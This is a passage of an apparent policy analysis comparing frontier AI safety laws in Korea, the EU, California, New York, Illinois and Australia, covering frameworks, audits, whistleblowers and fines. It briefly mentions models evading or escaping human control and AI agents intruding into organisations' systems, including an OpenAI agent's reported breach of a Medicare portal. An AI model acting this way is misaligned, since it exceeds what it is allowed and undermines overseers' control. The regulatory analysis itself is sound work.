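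Because the start-up did not train the model, the guideline advises it to check reported weaknesses, concentrate on testing inputs and outputs, add filters or fine-tune the model, follow security updates, and be ready to switch to another model. If the start-up cannot find out exactly what data the model was trained on, it can record the general type of source.

A developer has a harder problem if it publishes a model made for a listed use. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model designed to run waterworks without staff. It can describe the training data, warn of known faults and explain how to shut the model down. But it cannot inspect copies on computers it has no access to, or train engineers when it doesn't know who they are. Under the guideline, developers are only expected to make an effort to provide information. This makes the expectation easier to meet, but it does not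 make inspections or training possible.

The EU's exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems, so an EU provider would have duties for the same model. It would also struggle to monitor anonymous copies after release, but it could meet most of its other duties before release because they concern how it builds, tests and documents the system. In this respect, the EU's heavier requirements suit open-weight developers better than Korea's lighter ones.

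### The planned amendments

The government has accepted much of this criticism. In February 2026, the presidential AI council and the ministry issued Korea's AI Action Plan, a programme for 2026 to 2028. Park reports that Item 34 of the plan requires the ministry to revise the Act and the rules under it. He is not neutral here, because he chaired the academic subcommittee whose draft served as a prototype for the item.

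| Level | Changes that Item 34 asks the ministry to make |
|---|---|
| Act | Protect "affected persons" instead of "users" |
| Act | Divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers |
| Act | Clarify how far a developer is responsible for what later businesses do |
| Decree, notices and guidelines | Exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category |
| Decree, notices and guidelines | Identify who is responsible after a substantial change |
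| Decree, notices and guidelines | Adjust the duties for open-weight models when the business using the model is identifiable |
| Decree, notices and guidelines | Ease the burden on AI-using operators and simplify record-keeping |

In October 2025, the industry group CCIA also asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of businesses that build AI into their own services, and to use the word "user" only for the final recipient. The ministry was still reviewing the Act on 24 August 2026, according to BSA. It could make some of the smaller changes first in the two guidelines it is rewriting.

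Replacing "user" with "affected person" would correct the Act's aim, but someone must also have a duty to protect that person. Park would remove most duties at the deployment stage, such as real-time human oversight, and leave them to sector-specific laws. He would also make deployers responsible for the impact assessment, at first only in the public sector. Under his proposal, the Act would begin to protect job applicants but still would not require private employers to read their applications.

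That would be acceptable if Korean employment law already required employers to review AI recommendations properly, but Park identifies no such rule. A safer amendment would give businesses that use high-impact AI two limited duties: to assign a competent person to oversee it, and to explain its role in a decision when an affected person asks. The company that makes the decision would have both duties, and suppliers would no longer be responsible for what happens in workplaces they have no access to.

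## Publishing safety frameworks and being audited: US states and Australia's plan

Korea requires developers to send their safety results to a ministry, which has no duty to publish them. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to write their own safety frameworks, post them on their websites and follow them. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

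These three laws deal with catastrophic harm from very capable models, so they do not protect an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects. They correspond to Article 32 of the Korean Act and Article 55 of the EU Act.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The statute, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, a research archive of AI laws, sets two thresholds. A *frontier developer* has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer*, which has most of the duties, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

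California's compute threshold is practically the same as Korea's, but California adds no conditions about advanced technology or broad harm. If Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are roughly right, xAI and OpenAI count as frontier developers in California.

The revenue test leaves a gap for well-funded laboratories with low revenue. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $50 million a year. It would have to publish a basic report at release and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so the laboratory would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring its duties.

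An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. The bill also lost a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

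A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses whether a model has reached them
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft
- responds to critical safety incidents
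- manages the risks of its own use of a model, including a model that gets around human oversight

The company must explain its approach to outside assessment, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to hire an assessor.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's systemic risk. The model must contribute to harm on the scale described earlier and also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. An attack on a hospital in which criminals directed the hacking model step by step might therefore fall outside the definition, even if many patients died. The EU Code would expect a signatory to consider that attack under cyber offence.

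When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must cover details such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include this information in a system card, a document that describes a model and its tests.

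Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Models used inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before selling it. SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, so no transparency report is due during that time. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

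The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. That makes sense because a summary might describe how a model evaded its controls. But it makes the part of SB 53 covering the newest models much like Korea's confidential filing, except that the state receives a summary instead of the full results.

### Employees as a check

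SB 53 doesn't require audits, so a company's own staff are the people most likely to notice if it departs from its framework. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or an appropriate superior about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

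If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report doesn't receive that report.

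The definition of a protected employee is narrow, so an engineer on the product team who learns that colleagues discarded a bad test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

### What New York does differently

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature largely rewrote it in 2026 to resemble SB 53, and the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same two thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs slightly, however. A framework in California describes how a developer "approaches" each subject, while one in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's Attorney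 General could rely on that wording to challenge a framework that makes only general statements.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| Schedule for summaries on internal use | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the office accepts |
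| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No |
| Power to make further rules | Narrow: recognising equivalent federal rules on incidents | Broad: can include new reporting and publication duties |
| Who pays for supervision | The Act charges developers nothing | Large developers share the cost |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

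In both states, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its safety work, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The rule on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

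New York, unlike California, requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and people the state can contact. The company must renew the statement at least every two years. After notice and a hearing, it can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for missing or false information.

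This is close to a licence in form, but the Act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so by early 2027 the public should know which developers accept that the law covers them. Under the Korean system, this is not yet publicly known for any company.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the registration scheme on 21 September 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has since opened its online portal, with a deadline of 1 January. The summaries on internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the first period is January to March 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April.

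The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review frameworks. The centre could judge whether a company's tests are adequate, which few state officials can do. But the Act doesn't give the centre a right to examine unreleased models, so it may depend on what developers agree to show it. DIGIT is still small. Finance.ua reported a budget of $10.4 million for carrying out the Act, including computer systems, and the office's first full-time employee was announced only in September.

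New York's lack of a whistleblower clause matters less than the table suggests because Attorney General Letitia James invited AI workers in September 2026 to send her confidential complaints through a secure portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). The invitation doesn't protect employees there from dismissal, so they still depend on other laws for that protection.

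Hochul is considering further measures. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) mentions emergency mechanisms for isolating or shutting down an out-of-control model.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows the same model and adds an annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the audit duty starts a year later.

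The Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, and that this requirement was dropped for the same reason that the bill's revenue threshold was raised. Illinois will require audits two years earlier than California would have.

The developer must retain an independent third-party auditor, and the audit standard is mainly the developer's own framework. According to the law firm Akerman, auditors will determine whether developers follow their stated protocols, which California and New York have no clear way to verify. The Act also regulates access, reporting, record-keeping and publication for audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Outsiders should therefore learn something about the results, though a published summary could be much less informative than the auditor's full report.

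Suppose the company with the hacking model promises in its framework to make ten attempts at each of 50 test networks, to have a team outside development assess the results, and to apply extra safeguards if the model takes control of 20 per cent of the networks. An auditor can compare each promise with test logs, staff records and the date of release. If the company made only one attempt at each network, the auditor should find out.

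Now suppose the company writes in its framework only that it "conducts appropriate cyber testing before major releases". One attempt at each network would probably satisfy that promise, so the auditor would have little to report. Audits make precise frameworks more credible, but they also give companies a reason to write vague ones.

This kind of audit also differs from an evaluation of the model. The auditor might confirm that the company ran every test it promised without asking whether those tests would reveal a dangerous ability. An outside evaluator under the EU Code does address that question. A developer could therefore pass the Illinois audit with a model that an evaluator would consider unsafe, or fail it because of missing paperwork for a harmless model.

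The developer pays the auditor, as it does the EU's outside evaluators, so the legal definition of independence matters. A New York bill on verification, published by the State Senate, has a weak definition. It describes a third-party verifier as someone engaged by the developer who is not the developer's affiliate. A consultancy that earned most of its income from one AI company would meet that definition unless other provisions excluded it.

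Two California measures of September 2026 concern the people who do such checks. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Enrolment helps to exclude bad auditors, but developers still wouldn't have to hire a good one. Certification gives developers a reason to seek outside review, although certifiers that compete for customers may be tempted to make approval easy.

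The Illinois law also strengthens internal reporting by employees and allows only the state to regulate AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so Chicago can't add its own rules.

### When the framework itself is weak

A weak framework that the developer follows faithfully probably satisfies all three state laws. The California and New York laws list the subjects a framework must cover but set no maximum level of risk. A framework without capability thresholds would be defective, but one with very high thresholds would be hard to challenge, as long as the company assessed its models against them and was truthful about it.

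New York's legislators passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that version and removed the ban. On 15 May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would bring back part of the idea (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and review them every year. The bill suggests that the present law does not already have that effect.

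Another weak point is that a company can change its framework and release a model before the public learns of the change. The company with the hacking model gets its result of 32 per cent on 1 June, above its 20 per cent threshold. It raises the threshold to 35 per cent on 5 June and releases the model on 10 June without the extra safeguards. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so the public may not see them until 5 July, 25 days after release.

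The Attorney General could argue that the published framework still bound the company on 10 June. That is the better reading, because a duty to comply with a public document would mean little if the company could replace the document in private. But this isn't explicit in SB 53. The legislature could settle this by requiring companies to publish a weaker threshold before they rely on it.

Publication does make this change embarrassing, because the release report has to summarise the 32 per cent result and anyone who saved the old framework can check the result against it. The company might also face an ordinary negligence claim if the model later caused harm, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties under other laws in place. The claimant could then use the company's decision to raise the threshold four days after a bad result as evidence against it.

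### What publication and enforcement have shown

Many large developers published frameworks before any state required them to. California's legislature called this an industry best practice in SB 53, but also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave low scores to twelve companies' frameworks, which supports that finding. They could score the frameworks only because they were public, and nobody outside the ministry could do the same with submissions under Article 32.

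Researchers can read what a company promises in a public framework and see if it states no threshold for pausing development, but they usually can't see whether the company ran the tests it describes. The Illinois audit is therefore a real addition, even with its limits.

By the end of November 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no penalty under it appears to have become public. State attorneys general have acted against AI companies, but generally under broader consumer protection laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). A few states have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that entered other organisations' websites. Older laws suit such cases because they don't require 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage.

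New York has created a specialised unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws. Attorney General James announced it on 17 November and was still hiring lawyers for it later that month. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) advises companies to make sure that their public claims about AI match their documented practices. A published framework is such a claim, and the unit can compare it with what whistleblowers send in.

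### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, after an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
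- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that the developer chooses the evaluator. The institute would need enough skilled staff and computing power to test the largest models, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the staff will come from.

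The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the intrusion, including one to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company took no reasonable steps to stop. This would deal with weak frameworks more directly than the state laws do, because a company that followed its own framework could still be guilty if a court thought the framework unreasonable. The government has agreed only to consider such an offence. It has not published the full review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited national security as the reason.

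| Question | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which models and companies? | "The most sophisticated models"; no threshold |
| When does independent evaluation happen? | Undecided; possibly only after release |
| Can the regulator stop a release? | Not stated |
| How quickly must companies report incidents? | "Rapidly"; no number of hours or days |
| How large are the penalties? | "Significant"; no amount |
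| Can the state use an incident report against the company that sent it? | The announcement is silent; the review recommends exploring protections for reporting |
| When do the duties start? | No date; cash.ch expects a bill in early 2027 |

The timing of evaluation matters most, since tests on models already on sale find problems only after the public has been exposed to them.

Albanese called Australia a "first mover", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). That overstates Australia's position, because it has yet to publish a bill, while the EU and California already have duties in force. However, a general right for a public body to test frontier models would go beyond the US state laws.

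### Public promises, confidential files and supervised codes

| Rules | What the public sees | Who checks | Is a weak framework enough if the developer follows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Art. 32 | Nothing by right | The ministry, from the developer's filing | Unclear; the Act sets no standard for sufficient mitigation |
| EU, Art. 55 and the Code | A list of covered models; at most summaries of safety documents | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | No; the measures must also satisfy Article 55 |
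| California | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions | The Attorney General, helped by employees and outside readers | Probably |
| New York | The same, and a list of registered developers | DIGIT and the Attorney General | Probably, unless new rules set minimum standards |
| Illinois | Frameworks, release reports and some information on audits | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Probably |
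| Australia, as proposed | Frameworks | The AI Safety Institute and a new regulator | Undecided |

The American design gives the public the most information about developers' safety frameworks, while the EU gives its regulator the most power to challenge them. An AI Office official can ask why a company set its cyber threshold at 35 per cent and reject the answer. A reader in California can only criticise the figure, but thousands of people can do so, including researchers who know more about hacking than the official.

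Korea's design has neither advantage at present. The ministry could borrow from both systems by having developers publish a redacted summary of each submission.

### Federal law and the White House accord

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order lacks the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. The state laws therefore stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

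One of the order's proposed grounds is the First Amendment, which protects free speech and limits the government's power to force companies to speak. That argument would threaten the duty to publish a framework, the most distinctive part of the state design, more than the duty to send a confidential summary.

Congress does not appear to have overridden any of the three laws by the end of November 2026. Crowell & Moring describe them as a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers, and expect the congressional majorities elected that month to pursue federal AI legislation. A federal act could replace the state duties, or set a minimum and let the states go further. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let each state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

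In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so it changes none of the duties described above, and a company that drops its auditor breaks no law. From 2028, however, the Illinois Act will require the large developers it covers to have an outside auditor.

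## What regulators can demand, and the penalties

The largest fine under Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Both regulators must establish what the company did before imposing a fine, and the Commission also has stronger powers to investigate.

Suppose the company with the hacking model has a turnover of €40 billion a year. It releases the model in August 2027 and tells the regulators in Seoul and Brussels that, with safeguards on, the model took over only 3 of 50 test networks. In October, a former employee writes to both regulators that nobody ran this test.

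### A complaint in Seoul

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a complaint. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists the duties this covers: labelling AI-generated content, the safety duties in Article 32 (including the filing), and the duties for high-impact AI. The employee's letter is therefore enough for the ministry to open an investigation.

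The ministry can require the company to hand over materials, in this case the test logs, and can send officials to inspect its premises. If the company built the model in California, Korean officials cannot enter its office there, so they depend on what the company sends them.

It is unclear whether the company would be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley includes refusal among the breaches that lead to a fine, but Shin & Kim and Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* list only three such breaches, and refusal is not one of them. If the shorter list is right, the company could withhold its logs without being fined, and the ministry would have to decide the case on the employee's word and any other evidence it could find.

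If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. The obvious correction is to run the test and file the true result. The ministry might also order the company to stop supplying the model until then, arguing that every sale without tested safeguards continues the breach. The company would reply that Article 32 requires it to manage risks and contains no rule about sales. No court has yet decided between these readings.

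The ministry can fine the company only if it disobeys the order. For two other breaches, a fine can come first.

| Breach | Ministry's first step | Fine of up to 30 million won |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a service uses high-impact or generative AI (Art. 31) | Fine | Directly |
| Not appointing a required representative in Korea (Art. 36) | Fine | Directly |
| Not labelling AI-generated content (Art. 31) | Order | Only if the company ignores the order |
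| Not assessing or reducing a covered model's risks, or not filing the results (Art. 32) | Order | Only if the company ignores the order |
| Not taking the required measures for high-impact AI (Art. 34) | Order | Only if the company ignores the order |
| Not assessing the impact on rights (Art. 35) | None | Never |

The Korea Herald reported that fines follow only when a company ignores an order, which is true of the safety duties but not of the first two rows. The ministry can fine a company at once for failing to tell customers that its chatbot uses AI, but not for inventing a safety test. One defence of giving companies a warning first is that the quality of a risk assessment is a matter of judgement, whereas a missing notice is easy to prove, but this doesn't justify a warning for an invented result.

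The newspaper also reported that the Act has no criminal penalties. The Korea Legislation Research Institute does list a penalty provision, Article 42, but it applies to people who leak secrets they learned while serving on the national AI committee, not to developers.

### A representative in Seoul

A foreign operator without an office in Korea needs a local representative if it meets any of the four criteria given earlier (total revenue, AI revenue, daily users in Korea and past fines). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as meeting the criteria.

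The newspaper describes the threshold of 10 billion won in AI revenue as domestic sales, whereas Park and the International Trade Administration do not limit it to Korea. The difference matters to smaller developers such as the laboratory described earlier, whose revenue of $50 million a year is too small for most duties under California's law. If all that revenue comes from AI, the laboratory is far above the Korean threshold when worldwide sales count, but might be below it when only Korean sales do.

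According to Shin & Kim, a foreign company's representative in Korea submits the safety results for large models, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures for high-impact AI. Under the Act, a representative's breach of these duties counts as the company's own.

Requiring companies to appoint a representative gives the ministry an address for its orders, but no way to collect evidence from a head office abroad. The penalty is also weak, since a company that ignores the requirement risks a single fine that may be less than a year's fees for a representative.

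### The grace period

None of these steps is likely before 2027. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry promised a grace period of at least one year. Cooley describes it as a delay in fines, but Shin & Kim explain that it also covers investigations and corrective orders. For Article 32, the pause in orders matters more, because there can be no fine without an order.

The grace period grew out of a dispute over Article 40. According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, the ministry added the article at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, and the clause went through in a day. Businesses later objected that a complaint alone could trigger an investigation. In 2025, Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple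 a start-up, and that the government was considering exceptions in the Decree but had no clear criteria for them.

In April 2025, Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science and ICT committee, introduced a bill with other members to postpone enforcement for three years. Park reports that the bill failed to win support in the committee and that the National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any postponement. Asia Economy reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the committee on 29 October 2025 that he was considering a grace period because start-ups felt "significant pressure" over investigations. The ministry could grant a grace period without an Assembly vote.

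The ministry made an exception for serious cases, which Shin & Kim describe as social problems such as loss of life or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds "national damage". If an AI agent broke into a Korean government server without hurting anyone, the case could probably qualify only as national damage, and the ministry could reasonably decide either way. All the exceptions require harm that has already happened, so a fabricated safety test would not qualify until somebody suffered from it.

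By the start of December 2026, the ministry did not appear to have announced an extension or an end date. It may not need to announce an extension, because "at least one year" lets the period continue past 22 January 2027 until the ministry ends it. Officials said in January that they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, according to The Korea Herald. They could cite the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties to December 2027 to argue for more time on high-impact AI, but not on Article 32, because the EU can already enforce its duties for the most capable models.

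Companies have welcomed the delay. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, quotes Frederico Costa, a regional policy head at Amazon Web Services, as saying that it is right to spend the first year on guidance before enforcement. He argued that duties work best when standards and guidance already exist. That is a good reason to delay enforcing Article 32 while the ministry's notice is still a draft, since developers can hardly follow methods the ministry has yet to settle, and also a reason to finish the notice quickly. The duties have applied since January 2026, and a developer that kept no records during the grace period would have little to show an investigator afterwards.

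### A complaint in Brussels

The former employee can write to the AI Office through a confidential whistleblower channel, which has been open since November 2025. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can also send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office does not have to act on an alert, but ignoring a written warning from its own experts would be embarrassing if the model later caused harm.

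The Commission begins with Article 91, which lets it request the company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may talk to the company informally first. A formal request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the company has no logs of the test, it can say so, but if it refuses to answer or lies, it could be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover.

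If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Office can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can demand access to the model through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Suppose the evaluators try ten times to take over each of the 50 networks with the safeguards on, and succeed with 14 of them.

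Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk. It can also request that the company restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The company may offer commitments instead, such as limiting access to vetted security firms until it has better safeguards, and the Commission can make these binding. A company that does not comply with a request can be fined.

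Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke its duties, without giving it an order first. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

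| | Korea, Art. 32 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | Yes; the penalty for refusing is uncertain | Yes; a refusal can lead to a fine |
| Inspect premises | Yes, within Korea | No express power |
| Test the model | No express power | Yes |
| Require better safeguards | Yes, after finding a breach | Yes, after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| Take the model off the market | Uncertain | Yes |
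| Fine the original breach | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act leaves further detail to the Commission's own procedural rules. The rules on evaluations must cover how the Commission selects and involves outside experts, and the rules on fines must set out the procedure and the safeguards for the company. These rules matter because a company facing a billion-euro fine will look for any step the Commission missed.

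The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, found that people in the Korean industry expected little effect at home but thought that companies expanding abroad had to prepare. The AI Office reportedly began in August with binding requests for information, a natural first step. No fine or withdrawal appears to have been made public by the end of November. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so the first serious case will probably concern a newer model.

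### National authorities and the hiring tool

High-risk systems, such as the tool that ranks job applicants, come mainly under authorities in each member state. Under Article 74, they can see the provider's documentation and the system's training and testing data. They can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other ways of testing. They can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. They can also challenge a provider that wrongly classified its system as low-risk. The Korean ministry can do this only by arguing that the company has breached its high-impact duties.

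Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the main duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. If the maker of the hiring tool has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty is €120,000 instead of €15 million. An employer that uses the tool without proper human oversight can also be fined, whereas in Korea the ministry does not consider such an employer an operator. These powers will have little effect for high-risk duties until December 2027.

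### €1.2 billion or $20,000

For the company with the hacking model, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The maximum Korean fine of about €17,000 would be roughly 14 seconds of that company's revenue, but about 0.4 per cent of the hiring tool maker's turnover. As a share of turnover, the Korean maximum is therefore about 10,000 times larger for the small company, although Article 32 is aimed at the largest developers in the world.

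The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls the Korean approach "moderate". Korea's fine could hardly deter a large developer. Suppose a company skips the test, releases a month earlier and makes an extra €100 million in profit. In Korea, it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined. In the EU, if it expected the maximum fine, skipping the test would lose money on average once the chance of a fine passed about 8 per cent. If it expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed 83 per cent.

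The company can avoid the fine by obeying the order. It could release the model without running the test, run it only when the ministry orders it to, and pay nothing. Raising the cap to 3 per cent of turnover would not change that. To deter the first breach, the Assembly would also have to let the ministry fine a company for the breach itself.

The ministry replies that it wants compliance more than punishment, so it issues orders before fines. This is partly persuasive where an order would interrupt sales. If Korea accounts for 2 per cent of the company's revenue, a week's suspension would cost it about €15 million, almost 900 times the maximum fine. But the company would lose that money only if it obeyed the order, and the AI Basic Act doesn't appear to let the ministry impose daily penalties for continued disobedience or block the service.

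Most large companies would probably obey anyway. Korean banks and public bodies do not want to buy from a supplier that openly defies a ministry, and regulators elsewhere would notice. A company that thought the order was wrong would be more likely to go to court than to ignore it, and it might win. Park describes how the communications regulator penalised Facebook for rerouting its network connections in a way that worsened service for Korean users. In December 2023, the Supreme Court cancelled the sanctions because the rerouting did not fit the wording of the telecommunications law. Article 32 has no standard for sufficient mitigation, so a company could bring a similar challenge against an order to improve safeguards.

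Korea has been much tougher on data breaches. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue* reports that the online retailer Coupang was fined 624.6 billion won in June 2026 for leaking the data of 37.55 million people. That is more than 20,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. Data breach fines were then capped at 3 per cent of sales. Since September 2026, the cap has been 10 per cent of total revenue in the worst cases, which include a company that disobeys a corrective order and then suffers a breach. The regulator can reduce a fine by up to 40 per cent if the company had already invested in data protection.

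The Assembly could copy this for Article 32. A developer that disobeyed an order, and whose model then caused the harm the order was meant to prevent, would pay a share of its revenue. It would pay less if it had paid for thorough testing. This would fit the ministry's own theory, because it would give companies a strong reason to take orders seriously. For now, a developer whose model leaks Korean users' data has far more to fear from the privacy regulator than from the ministry.

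None of these fines compensates victims. At a conference in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the lack of adequate procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI acting on its own causes an accident, and for helping the victims, 김 reported. A hospital that the hacking model had disabled would have to sue for compensation, though an official finding that the company had fabricated its test would make the lawsuit much easier.

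### Stopping a model in time

Korea's ministry has little chance of stopping a dangerous release, because the safety results may reach it after the model is on sale and it must find a breach before it can issue an order. It may also be reluctant to intervene. According to 서울신문, Bae said in September 2026 that Korea was in no position to slow down AI development, and spoke instead of taking responsibility for speed.

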